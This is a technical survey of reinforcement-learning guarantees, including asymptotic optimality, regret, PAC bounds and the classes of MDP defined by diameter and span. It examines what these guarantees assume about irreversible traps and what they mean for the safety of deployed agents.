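# Reinforcement-learning agents that perform well in the limit: what the guarantees say, what they assume about the environment, and what they are worth for safety

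## Background: agents, environments, rewards and discounting

Reinforcement learning is the study of systems that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. The system is called the agent, and whatever responds to its actions is the environment. The agent starts without knowing how the environment works, and nobody tells it which actions are right. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it must use these rewards to work out how to act. Programs that learn this way have learned to play backgammon and dozens of Atari video games.

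For some reinforcement-learning agents, there is a mathematical proof that they will eventually act as well as any agent could in their environment. Such proofs can cover a huge range of environments, so an engineer who has to vouch for an autonomous machine might reasonably hope to rely on one. Whether the engineer can do so depends on details that the phrase "eventually optimal" leaves out, so the definitions matter. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) sets out most of them, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) still uses nearly the same set.

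### The interaction loop

At each time step, the agent chooses an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are the movements of its motors and the data packets it sends, and whose observations come from cameras and other sensors. Its reward might come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. The theory is the same in either case. The usual assumptions are only that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the sets of possible actions and observations are finite.

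The history is the complete record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy maps each possible history to an action, or to probabilities of actions. An environment maps each history and next action to a probability distribution over the next observation and reward. Together, the policy and environment determine the probability of any given history, which is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each observation and reward that follows.

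This model, which the theorems assume, treats the agent as strictly separate from its environment. Leike points out that the separation is accurate for a chess program but often false for agents in the real world, since the computer that runs a robot is part of the robot's environment.

Every guarantee holds for a particular set of environments, called an environment class. The agent may have the whole class as a list of hypotheses, but it does not know which of these environments it is in. A class can be as small as a handful of slot machines or as large as the set of all computable environments, which contains everything that a computer program with access to random numbers could simulate. A guarantee for all computable environments assumes very little. Leike argues that even our physical universe probably belongs to this class, because the current theories of quantum mechanics and general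 relativity are computable.

### Value, and why it needs normalising

An agent with an endless future can collect an infinite total of reward, and infinite totals are useless for comparing policies. Theorists therefore give each step k a discount weight γₖ, choosing the weights so that they add up to a finite sum. Write Γₜ for the weight that remains from step t onwards, γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ + … . The value of a policy from a history h that ends just before step t is then

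V(h) = (1/Γₜ) × the expected sum of γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t. The optimal value V*(h) is the highest value that any policy could reach from the same history, and the gap V*(h) − V(h) measures how far the agent falls short. Both values start from the same history, including whatever damage the agent has already done in it.

Without the factor 1/Γₜ, a limit guarantee would be meaningless, because even an agent that learned nothing would meet it. In geometric discounting, the most common scheme, step t has weight γ to the power t for some fixed γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, the remaining weight Γₜ is 99 at step 1 and about 0.004 at step 1,000. Suppose that one agent earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step and another always earns 0. Without normalisation, the gap between their values is about 0.004 at step 1,000 and keeps shrinking towards zero. Dividing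 by Γₜ restores the gap to 1. Lattimore and Hutter say the factor is there to keep values comparable in the limit. It also keeps every value between 0 and 1.

Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.99, the normalised value equals 1% of the current reward plus 99% of the expected normalised value at the next step.

### The effective horizon

The effective horizon measures how far ahead such an agent looks. At step t, it is the smallest number of steps k for which the weight beyond them, Γₜ₊ₖ, is at most a small fraction ε of the total Γₜ. Events after the horizon can change the value by at most ε. With ε = 0.01, the horizon is the shortest stretch of future that carries at least 99% of the weight.

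Under geometric discounting, the ratio Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ is γᵏ. For γ = 0.99, the condition is 0.99ᵏ ≤ 0.01, which first holds at k = 459. The ratio does not depend on the step number t, so the agent looks 459 steps ahead no matter how long it has been running.

Suppose instead that step t has weight 1/(t(t+1)), which equals 1/t − 1/(t+1). In the sum from t onwards, all terms cancel except the first, so Γₜ = 1/t. The ratio Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ is then t/(t+k), which falls to 0.01 when k = 99t. The horizon is therefore 99 steps at step 1 and 99,000 steps at step 1,000. It grows in proportion to the agent's age, and from the fifth step on it is longer than the geometric agent's horizon.

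Lattimore and Hutter give two reasons for allowing weights of this second sort. First, people generally become less short-sighted as they grow older, and an artificial agent should be free to do the same. Second, whether an agent with a given limit guarantee exists can depend on how its horizon grows.

### Exploration and exploitation

The two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, is the simplest setting in which an agent has to learn by acting. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.5, while arm B gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The agent knows A's reward but not the probability for B. It tries B twice, then sticks with whichever arm has the higher average. In one run out of 25, both tries of B give 0. The agent then pulls A forever and gets 0.3 less reward per step on average than it would from B. It never discovers its mistake, because pulling A gives no information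 about B.

An agent exploits when it takes the action that looks best on present evidence, and explores when it takes a different action to learn from the result. An agent that only exploits can end up predicting the results of its own actions perfectly while being badly wrong about the actions it doesn't take. Leike makes this precise for agents that learn by Bayesian updating over a class of environments that includes the true one. Their estimate of the value of their own policy converges to the true value, but they may permanently undervalue a better policy that they never try.

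In a bandit, this problem is easy to fix. At step t, the agent can pick an arm at random with probability 1/t and otherwise exploit. It will make only about 14 random picks in the first million steps, but it never stops making them, so it keeps sampling both arms and its estimates converge to the true values. Exploration is easy in bandits because a single pull is a complete experiment and a bad pull loses only one step's reward. In most other environments, an experiment can take many actions, and a bad action can reduce later rewards too.

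### Markov decision processes and traps

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent sees the environment's current state and chooses an action, and the next state and reward depend only on that state and action. Actions can therefore affect later rewards as well as the next one. A bandit is an MDP with one state. Leike notes that most Atari games are also MDPs if the state is the last four frames on the screen. A trip to the supermarket is not an MDP if the state is what the shopper can see, because the shopper also has to remember what is missing at home. In such cases the agent needs the whole history. One can formally treat that history as the state, but then the agent never visits the same state twice, and the standard methods for MDPs rely on visiting each state many times.

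In some environments, an agent can make a permanent mistake. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, describe an MDP with three states: a starting state, "heaven" and "hell". From the start, one action leads to heaven and the other to hell. The agent then stays there forever, whatever it does, and gets a reward of 1 at every step in heaven or 0 at every step in hell. Hell is a trap, a set of states or histories that the agent cannot leave and from which it can get only low reward.

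Suppose the agent knows this layout except for which action leads where, and both arrangements are equally likely. However it chooses its first move, the agent has an even chance of ending in hell, so its expected loss over T steps is at least T/2, half of the available reward. Learning cannot help, because the agent can only find out which action leads where by taking one, and it cannot undo that move.

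In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) defines a trap as a state that, once entered, makes the agent's total shortfall grow in proportion to time. In Kosoy's example, an agent earns 1 per step for as long as it repeats one action, but taking the other action reduces its reward to zero permanently. A second environment swaps the roles of the two actions, so every algorithm fails badly in one environment or the other.

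A lost video game can be restarted, but irreversible mistakes are common outside games. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. Much of the theory excludes such traps by assumption. It requires either that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy (a communicating MDP) or that it can always regain nearly all the value after a run of bad actions (a recoverable environment).

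### Bayesian agents and AIXI

In Bayesian updating over a class of environments, the agent starts with a prior that gives each environment a positive weight, with the weights summing to 1. After each step, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability of the latest observation and reward under that environment, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

Suppose the agent in the bandit above gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Under the first, arm B gives a reward with probability 0.8, and under the second, with probability 0.2. Two failures in a row have probability 0.04 under the first hypothesis and 0.64 under the second, so the weight of the first falls from 1/2 to 1/17.

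A Bayes-optimal agent follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under its weights. That expectation includes the reward it could later gain by using what it learns, so the agent explores if and only if it expects to gain more reward later than it gives up now. After the two failures, the expected reward from arm B on the next pull is only about 0.24, against a certain 0.5 from A. With a discount factor of 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent still tries B again, because a one-in-seventeen chance of gaining 0.3 at every later step outweighs the expected loss on the next pull. After enough failures, it stops trying B permanently.

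Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. It is the Bayes-optimal agent whose class contains all computable environments and whose prior gives more weight to simpler ones, meaning those that a shorter program can generate. Programs can only approximate AIXI, so it serves as a theoretical model of a very capable agent.

The approximations of AIXI used in experiments with exploration are modest. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) compared several variants of AIXI in 10-by-10 mazes.

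According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent achieves a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by AIXI's own prior. Another agent may well do better in any single environment. The optimality is therefore relative to that prior, and it does not establish how well AIXI performs in the environment it is actually in.

### Why theorists speak of the limit

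No agent can act optimally from the first step in every environment of a rich class, because the best first action differs between environments. An agent therefore has to learn, and how long that takes depends on the environment, which it does not know.

Suppose an environment gives no reward until the agent enters a code of thirty consecutive actions, each "left" or "right", and gives a reward of 1 at every step after that. There are more than a billion such codes. An agent can try fewer than a million of them in a million steps, so for nearly every code it will still have received no reward, although an agent that knew the code could reach the maximum reward in thirty steps. Allowing more steps does not help in general, because for any number of steps there are computable environments that accept no code until that many have passed.

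For MDPs without traps, with known numbers of states and actions, theorists have explicit bounds on how much reward an agent loses while it learns. For classes as large as the class of all computable environments, *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes concrete rates of convergence as "likely impossible". Theorists can still prove that the gap between V* and V goes to zero as the number of steps grows without bound, either at every step, on average over time or in expectation.

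A limit guarantee does not constrain the agent's behaviour over any finite period, which Leike remarks is odd given that discounting favours the present. At its first step, the agent with discount factor 0.99 places 99% of the weight on the next 459 steps, and the guarantee allows any behaviour during those steps.

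## Stating what "performs well in the limit" means

A limit guarantee has to specify in what sense the agent's shortfall disappears, and whether that shortfall is measured against the best policy from the agent's present situation or the best policy from the first step. The starting point matters more than anything else in the definition, because an agent can ruin its situation and then match the best policy still available to it.

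### How the gap can vanish

Let gₜ be the gap V*(h) − V(h) for the history h just before step t. It lies between 0 and 1, and it varies from run to run because the environment's responses and the agent's choices may be random. Lattimore and Hutter introduced the strong and weak guarantees in the list below, and Leike and colleagues set out all four according to their type of convergence. In each case the condition must hold in every environment of the class, on the histories that the agent itself generates. (For a self-optimising policy, the gap must vanish even on histories that the policy did not generate.)

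- Strong asymptotic optimality: gₜ → 0 with probability 1. In practically every run, the gap eventually drops below any given threshold and stays there.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₜ)/t → 0 with probability 1. The gap can be large infinitely often, as long as it is large in a vanishing fraction of steps.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean: E[gₜ] → 0. The average here runs over all possible runs at one fixed step, not over the steps of one run.
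- Asymptotic optimality in probability: for every ε > 0, P(gₜ > ε) → 0. At a late enough step, only a tiny share of runs have a gap above ε.

Optimality in mean and optimality in probability are equivalent because the gap is always between 0 and 1. If the expected gap at some step is 0.0001, at most 1% of runs have a gap above 0.01 at that step. Conversely, if 1% of runs have a gap above 0.01, the expected gap is below 0.02.

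Strong asymptotic optimality implies all the others. If the gap goes to zero in a run, so does its running average. If nearly every run eventually keeps its gap below 0.01 for good, the share of runs whose gap exceeds 0.01 at step t goes to zero as t grows.

Lattimore and Hutter admit that the running average in the weak definition looks a little arbitrary. It lets the agent make serious errors in a vanishing fraction of steps, because they believe any agent must make such errors to learn its true environment. They could have allowed only about log n serious errors in n steps, but they chose the most permissive version that still made sense to them. Even that turned out to be too demanding for some discount schemes.

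Lattimore and Hutter also explain the difference between their two definitions through exploration. They say a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop exploring, while a weakly optimal one may explore forever, but less and less often. With a fixed horizon, this is right for a bandit agent that decides deterministically when to try the worse arm, but not for every randomised agent. For example, suppose an agent tries a random arm with probability 1/t at step t. Its value before step t is an average over whether it will explore, so the possible loss from exploring is weighted by its probability. As that probability goes to zero, so does the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value, although the agent never stops exploring.

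Kim and Lee use a more lenient form of the strong guarantee, strong asymptotic ε-optimality. The designer fixes a tolerance ε in advance, and the condition is that

lim sup gₜ ≤ ε with probability 1,

meaning that the gap eventually stays below any number larger than ε. Their agent needs the tolerance because it takes a random action with a constant probability forever. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, their theorem requires that probability to be at most one in 10,000. A strongly optimal agent satisfies the condition for every ε. An agent that satisfies it for a single ε may be neither weakly optimal nor optimal in mean, since it can fall short by ε at every step. A permanent gap of 0.1 in a bandit costs 100,000 units of reward in a million steps.

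### From where the agent stands, or from the start

In all the definitions so far, V* is the best value obtainable from the agent's current history. Regret uses a different standard. The regret after m steps is

R(m) is the highest expected total reward any policy could earn in steps 1 to m, minus the agent's expected total reward in those steps.

*On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues) describes regret as the reward lost by not having followed the optimal policy from the beginning. Rewards are undiscounted, and the optimal policy is chosen with full knowledge of the environment. (Some guarantees compare the agent with a mentor's policy instead.) Regret after m steps, R(m), is sublinear if R(m)/m goes to zero as m grows. An agent that loses 0.1 per step forever has linear regret. An agent whose regret is √m has lost 1,000 after a million steps, or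 0.001 per step on average, and that average keeps falling. Leike calls a class of problems learnable if some algorithm has a sublinear regret guarantee for it.

An agent caught in a trap can be asymptotically optimal and still have the largest possible regret. Suppose an agent in Osband and Van Roy's environment takes the action that leads to hell, and the rewards of heaven (1 per step) and hell (0 per step) begin at step 1. From step 2 onwards, no policy can get any reward, so V* = 0. The agent also gets none, so V = 0 and the gap stays at zero forever. The agent is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal, and so also optimal in the weak, in-mean and in-probability senses. Its regret after a million steps is a million, the maximum possible.

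The problem with the definition remains even if we require the agent to succeed in several environments. Suppose we add a second environment in which the two actions swap roles. After the first step, all actions have the same effect in both environments, so every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class, even though no policy has sublinear regret in both environments.

Directly after defining asymptotic optimality, Lattimore and Hutter remark that an agent would count as optimal even if it "actively undertook a policy" that led to an inescapable "hell" state. They call this problem a seemingly unavoidable consequence of learning in environments that have such states. Leike and colleagues write that asymptotic optimality "has to be taken with a grain of salt", because it gives the agent no incentive to avoid traps. They add that the agent even has to explore the traps, since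 any of them might hide something valuable.

The damage is unavoidable, but choosing a definition that ignores it is less so. Regret does count the damage, although no agent can guarantee low regret in such environments. The word "optimal" in a proof of asymptotic optimality is therefore not evidence that the agent has kept its good options open.

Discounting can make the two standards conflict even when the agent knows everything. Suppose that one opening action brings a reward of 1 for 100 steps and then 0 forever, while the other brings 0 for 100 steps and then 1 forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the weight, so the optimal discounted policy takes the early reward, which is worth 0.63 against 0.37 for the later one. Over a million steps, it earns 100, while the other action would have earned 999,900. The optimal policy can therefore have linear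 regret, as Leike points out for environments that do not allow recovery. If the environment does allow recovery and the discounting is well behaved, optimality in mean implies sublinear regret.

### Agents that never stop making mistakes

Sublinear regret does not imply asymptotic optimality either. Leike and colleagues show this with a two-armed bandit in which one arm always pays 1 and the other 0. The agent pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the good arm at all other steps. In the first million steps it makes 20 bad pulls, so its regret is 20. Doubling the number of steps adds only one more bad pull, so regret grows logarithmically with the number of steps.

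Suppose the discount factor is 0.99. The current reward then carries 1% of the weight, so just before each bad pull the agent's value is at least 0.01 below the optimal value of 1. Bad pulls happen infinitely often, at step 524,288 as at step 4, so the gap does not go to zero and the agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal. It is not optimal in mean either, because nothing here is random and the expected gap therefore equals the actual gap.

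The agent is weakly optimal, though. A bad pull lowers the value by 0.01 at its own step, by 0.0099 one step earlier, and by slightly less at each step before that. The reductions from each bad pull add up to at most 1. Over the first million steps, the gaps therefore sum to at most about 20 and their average is at most about 0.00002, which keeps falling as the agent continues. The agent also satisfies Kim and Lee's condition with a tolerance of 0.01, but not with any smaller one.

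Whether an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal depends on the discounting as well as on its actions. Suppose step t has weight 1/(t(t+1)) instead, so the agent's horizon grows with its age. One missed reward at step t then carries only a fraction 1/(t+1) of the remaining weight. The gap at step 524,288, including the effect of all later bad pulls, is about 0.0000025. The gap goes to zero over time, so the same sequence of pulls is now strongly asymptotically optimal.

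Practical algorithms for MDPs have a more troublesome version of this pattern. *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes* (Boone and Gaujal, 2025) studies algorithms such as UCRL2 and KLUCRL, which plan as though the most favourable MDP consistent with the data were the true one. These algorithms keep a policy for a whole episode and typically replace it only when the number of times they have taken some action in some state has doubled. Late in a run, that can take a very long time, and the agent keeps following the policy until then even if it is a bad one. In a simulated run of KLUCRL, the stretches of suboptimal play kept getting longer well after the initial learning phase.

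To measure this, Boone and Gaujal add up the expected loss over T steps, starting when the agent switches from an optimal policy to one that may be suboptimal. They call the worst such loss, in the limit of late episodes, the regret of exploration. Under the doubling rule, this regret grows in proportion to T in MDPs where exploration never ends, even though the total regret from step 1 is sublinear. A different rule for ending episodes makes the regret of exploration logarithmic in two classes of MDP and leaves the ordinary regret guarantees mostly intact. An agent with a good regret bound can therefore still have long lapses arbitrarily late in its run, so an engineer who cares about lapses needs a separate bound on them.

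Optimality in mean also does not imply weak optimality, because an agent can have long lapses at random times. Suppose the agent faces the same bandit, with rewards 0 and 1, and block n runs from step 2ⁿ to step 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. At the start of block n, the agent picks the bad arm with probability 1/n and otherwise the good one, and it keeps to that arm until the block ends. The expected gap in block n is at most 1/n, which goes to zero, so the agent is optimal in mean. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite and the choices are independent, so with probability 1 the agent picks the bad arm in infinitely many blocks. Each block contains about half of all the steps taken by the time it ends, so at the end of each of these blocks the running average of the gap is close to 1/2 or higher, and it cannot converge to zero.

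Leike and colleagues prove a similar split for Thompson sampling, which is asymptotically optimal in mean but not strongly so. The algorithm repeatedly draws one environment at random from the agent's current beliefs and, for one effective horizon, follows the policy that would be optimal in that environment. They leave open whether it is weakly optimal.

The table shows which guarantees each of the three constructed agents satisfies, with a discount factor of 0.99. A column with a "yes" for one guarantee and a "no" for another shows that an agent can satisfy the first without satisfying the second.

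| Guarantee | Trapped at step 1 | Errs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … | Errs in random blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | yes | no | no |
| Strong within ε, for ε below 1 | yes | only if ε ≥ 0.01 | no |
| In mean or in probability | yes | no | yes |
| Weak | yes | yes | no |
| Sublinear regret | no | yes | yes |

### Probably approximately correct bounds

None of these guarantees limits the number of mistakes. A probably approximately correct (PAC) bound does. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, define it for tasks that come in episodes of fixed length, each with a fresh start. Let N(ε) be the number of episodes in which the agent's policy falls short of the best expected reward by more than ε. The agent is (ε, δ)-PAC if

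P(N(ε) > F) ≤ δ,

where F is a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the episode length, 1/ε and log(1/δ). In words, with probability at least 1 − δ the agent makes no more than F mistakes larger than ε, ever. For a single unbroken run, the usual definition counts time steps instead of episodes.

Leike and colleagues describe optimality in mean as essentially a weaker variant of PAC without a rate. For any ε and δ, the probability of a gap above ε eventually falls below δ, but the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. The agent with random blocks illustrates a further difference. It is optimal in mean, but in almost every run its gap comes close to 1 infinitely often, so no finite F can bound its mistakes.

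PAC bounds ignore any error smaller than ε. With ε = 0.1, an agent may lose 0.05 in every episode, or 50,000 over a million episodes, and still meet the bound. Dann and colleagues note that many PAC algorithms behave like this because they stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of the best. Regret counts every loss, but it doesn't distinguish a few large losses from many small ones. In Dann and colleagues' example of drug treatment, an algorithm with the best possible regret bound could still give infinitely many patients the worst available treatment.

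No agent can guarantee both a PAC bound and sublinear expected regret, even in two-armed bandits. Suppose that arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and arm B with probability 0.5, and that the PAC tolerance is smaller than the difference. With high probability, a PAC agent must stop pulling B after finitely many pulls. Now suppose that B's probability is 0.7 instead. B's early results may by chance look as poor as they did in the first bandit, in which case the agent again stops pulling B and loses 0.1 per step forever. This possibility makes its expected regret linear. Dann and colleagues conclude that an agent must pull both arms infinitely often to keep expected regret sublinear in every such bandit, and a PAC bound rules that out.

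They propose a stronger criterion, Uniform-PAC, under which a single agent has to meet the bound for all values of ε simultaneously:

P(N(ε) > F(1/ε, log(1/δ)) for some ε > 0) ≤ δ.

The agent then cannot keep making a fixed small error, because that error would exceed some smaller ε in every episode. With probability at least 1 − δ, its policies converge to optimal ones, and its realised total loss grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes. Dann and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves this for finite episodic MDPs. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise stresses that an algorithm tuned to one ε can behave arbitrarily at other accuracy levels.

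Uniform-PAC still allows failure with probability up to δ. With δ = 0.01, up to one run in a hundred may go wrong permanently, so a Uniform-PAC agent can have linear expected regret even though nearly all its runs go well. Strong asymptotic optimality, by contrast, allows failure only with probability zero.

It also matters that every episode starts from the same conditions. At the start of each episode, the best policy from the agent's current state is also the best policy from the start, and a trap can spoil only the episode in which the agent falls into it. In a single unbroken run, PAC bounds usually measure the shortfall from the agent's current state, and Lattimore and Hutter observe that PAC algorithms for arbitrary finite MDPs then have the same problem with inescapable states. The agent that walked into the trap at step 1 has a large gap at that step and none afterwards, so it has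 made only one mistake in the whole run, and every PAC bound allows at least one.

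## Choosing what to assume about undoing mistakes

No agent can have sublinear regret in every environment, so a designer who wants a regret guarantee must first decide which environments to exclude. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the example of the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads permanently to heaven (a reward of 1 per step) and the other to hell (0 per step). If an agent that can't tell the actions apart starts with action 1 with probability p, its expected regret after T steps is (1 − p)T when action 1 leads to heaven and pT when action 2 does. These add up to T, so the agent's expected regret is at least T/2 in one of the two environments. Tossing a coin gives exactly T/2 in both, which is the best worst case any rule can achieve. If waiting brings no reward, an agent that waits forever has regret T in both.

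Some work on constrained MDPs assumes that the agent knows in advance which actions are catastrophic or starts with a policy it knows to be safe. Other work gives the agent a mentor to consult. Most regret theory instead assumes that the agent can undo its mistakes, an assumption that has stronger and weaker versions.

### Resets and episodes

The simplest assumption is that something returns the agent to the starting state at regular intervals. Suppose this happens every 100 steps in Heaven or Hell. An agent that picks hell first loses 100, learns which action leads where, and picks heaven in every later episode. Its total regret is at most 100, however long it runs.

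For this to work, the reset must restore everything that affects later rewards. Resetting a game or simulator does this exactly, but restarting a robot's software doesn't repair anything the robot has broken. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* accepts that developers could train an agent entirely in laboratories where every error is recoverable, but argues that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations once it leaves. In that case, a guarantee for episodes covers training but not deployment.

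### Classes of MDP without resets

For a single unbroken run, theorists restrict which MDPs the agent may face. The table lists the standard classes of MDPs with finitely many states and actions, roughly from strictest to most permissive. "Policy" here means a rule that chooses actions based only on the current state.

| Class | Requirement | Example that the class admits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ergodic | Every policy keeps returning to every state | A machine with two states that switches with probability 0.1 at each step, whatever the agent does |
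| Unichain | Every policy settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting; it may leave other states for good | The same machine with a start-up state that it leaves after the first step |
| Communicating | From any state, some policy reaches any other | Two rooms, with one action for staying and one for changing rooms |
| Weakly communicating | A communicating set of states, plus states that every policy eventually leaves for good | The two rooms with an entrance hall whose door locks behind the agent |
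| Multichain | None | Heaven or Hell |

Neither the communicating class nor the unichain class contains the other. The two-room example is communicating but not unichain, because a policy that always stays put remains in whichever room it starts in. The machine with the start-up state is unichain but not communicating, because it can never return to that state. Ergodic MDPs belong to both classes, and the weakly communicating class contains all three.

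Ergodicity is a much stronger assumption than the ability to undo a mistake. It requires that every policy, however careful or careless, eventually returns to every state. Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, notes that the paper's example MDPs are all communicating and none is ergodic. Some writers use "ergodic" loosely to mean "communicating", so a reader of a safety claim should check which property the proof relies on.

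Weak communication allows some irreversible steps. An agent that leaves the entrance hall without collecting the reward there can never return for it. But every policy leaves the hall sooner or later, so the agent loses only a limited total reward, and the best long-run average reward is the same from every state. In Heaven or Hell, that average is 1 from one state and 0 from another. Over a long run, an irreversible step adds little regret unless it lowers the best average the agent can still reach.

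### The diameter

Communicating MDPs differ greatly in how long a mistake takes to undo. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with the diameter:

D is the largest value, over all pairs of different states s and s′, of the smallest expected number of steps in which any policy gets from s to s′.

The diameter D depends only on the transitions, not on the rewards, and is finite exactly when the MDP is communicating. Suppose a machine breaks if the agent overloads it, and each attempt at repair succeeds with probability 0.001. Breaking it takes one step and repairing it takes 1,000 on average, so D = 1,000. If the probability of repair is one in a million, D is a million, and if it is zero, D is infinite. The theory sharply separates infinite1 D from finite D, although for an agent with only a thousand steps left, a one-in-a-million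 chance of repair is almost the same as none.

### Optimism: the UCRL2 algorithm

Jaksch and colleagues' algorithm, UCRL2, is the standard example of how an agent can exploit a finite diameter D. The designer gives it the number of states S and the number of actions A, but not D, and chooses δ, the probability with which the guarantee may fail. The algorithm then repeats four steps.

1. For every state and action, the agent counts its visits N so far and works out the average reward and the observed frequencies of the next states.
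2. It forms the set of all MDPs that are plausible given these data. Each mean reward may differ from the observed average by at most √(7 log(2SAt/δ) / 2N), where t is the current step. The transition probabilities for each state and action may differ from the observed frequencies by at most √(14 S log(2At/δ) / N), adding up the differences over all next states. (For a pair with no visits, N counts as 1.)
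3. It finds a policy that is nearly optimal in the most favourable of these MDPs. To do so, it computes the value of each state over one more step at a time. At each stage, it credits every action with the highest plausible reward, and shifts as much probability as the limits allow from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one.
4. It follows this policy until its count for some action in some state has doubled, then returns to step 1. These "episodes" are only planning periods, and the environment does not reset between them.

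The true MDP is in the plausible set with high probability, so the optimistic forecast is at least about as high as the best achievable average. An agent that earns what it forecast is therefore acting nearly optimally. If it earns less, the error comes from actions whose limits are still wide, and these narrow each time the agent tries those actions. For an action it has never tried, the plausible set includes an MDP in which that action leads directly to the best state. The agent therefore favours untried actions, which is a sound way to learn only if it can recover from their effects.

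Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, from any starting state and for every T above 1,

regret after T steps ≤ 34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

Regret here is T times the best long-run average reward, minus the reward the agent collects. The first term differs from the best expected total reward by at most order D.

In step 3, the diameter D limits how much the values of two states can differ over a given number of steps. An agent in the worse state can travel to the better one in D steps on average and then act as if it had started there. It misses at most about D rewards of at most 1 each, so the values differ by at most about D. A visit to a state and action whose transition limit is w therefore adds at most about D · w to the regret. The limits shrink as 1/√N, and summing 1/√N over T steps spread across SA pairs gives at most about 2.4 · √(SAT). Multiplying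 by D and by the factor √(14 S log(2AT/δ)) from step 2 gives the theorem's D · S · √(AT), apart from the logarithm and the constant.

If the diameter is infinite, there is no limit on how much reward an error in the transition probabilities can lose, so the bound is uninformative. If the diameter is finite but large, the bound is still uninformative until T is large enough, because an agent can lose at most 1 per step and therefore never more than T in total.

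A better algorithm could reduce the dependence on D but not remove it. Jaksch and colleagues show that for any algorithm, any S and A of at least 10, any D of at least 20 log_A S, and any T of at least DSA, there is an MDP with these parameters in which the expected regret is at least

0.015 · √(D · S · A · T).

Apart from constants and the logarithm, the two bounds differ by a factor of √(DS). So every learner loses more reward in the worst case when mistakes take longer to undo.

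The same idea also works when the environment changes. If the MDP changes ℓ − 1 times and its diameter never exceeds D, restarting UCRL2 at suitable intervals keeps the regret below 65 · ℓ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) · D · S · √(A log(T/δ)), again with probability at least 1 − δ. Restarting works because the agent can still reach any state from wherever the last change left it.

### What researchers proved in 2025 and 2026

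The bounds above concern the worst MDP for a given T. For one fixed communicating MDP, regret can grow far more slowly. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, prove a lower bound for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T in every MDP of the class. In an MDP M, such an algorithm has regret of at least K(M) · log T, up to terms that grow more slowly than log T. The constant K(M) measures the least regret that exploration must incur to rule out every rival MDP, meaning one that looks identical to M along M's optimal routes but has different optimal policies. Boone then gives an algorithm that matches this bound in all communicating MDPs, under mild conditions on the set of MDPs considered.

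Even then, moving between regions is part of the problem. Boone and Maillard show that if an MDP has several regions where the agent can earn the best average reward, the agent has to keep visiting all of them, more than logarithmically often, and plan its exploration around the routes between them. In ergodic MDPs, tractable algorithms already reach the lower bound. In communicating MDPs, even checking whether an exploration plan gathers enough evidence is coNP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The result also leaves the slower-growing terms unspecified, so it gives no number for any particular T.

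In a weakly communicating MDP, the diameter can be infinite, because an agent that has left the entrance hall can never return. Researchers therefore use the span, which is the largest difference in total reward that the choice of starting state makes under optimal long-run play. In the broken-machine example, suppose a working machine earns 0.5 per step and a broken one earns nothing. An agent that starts with a broken machine earns 0.5 less per step for about 1,000 steps, so the span is about 500, half the diameter. The span never exceeds the diameter, and it is finite in every weakly communicating MDP.

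*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm whose regret in any weakly communicating MDP is of order √(span · S · A · T), ignoring logarithms. This is the best possible rate. An earlier efficient algorithm had the same rate, but only once T exceeded span¹⁰ · S⁴⁰ · A²⁰. The new one needs T to exceed span² · S³ · A, or span · S³ · A if the designer knows the span beforehand. The span is how much reward a mistake can lose, and an agent that doesn't know it must give up some reward to find out. Part of the advantage of knowing the span is unavoidable, because without that knowledge no algorithm can make its lower-order losses grow more slowly than the square of the span.

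The issue remains even with access to a simulator. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) studies learners that can sample what follows any action in any state, which amounts to being able to reset to any state. Its optimal result for weakly communicating MDPs still needs the span as an input. A simpler method doesn't need the span, but the number of samples it requires depends on the diameter of the MDP, or of its communicating part if the MDP is only weakly communicating.

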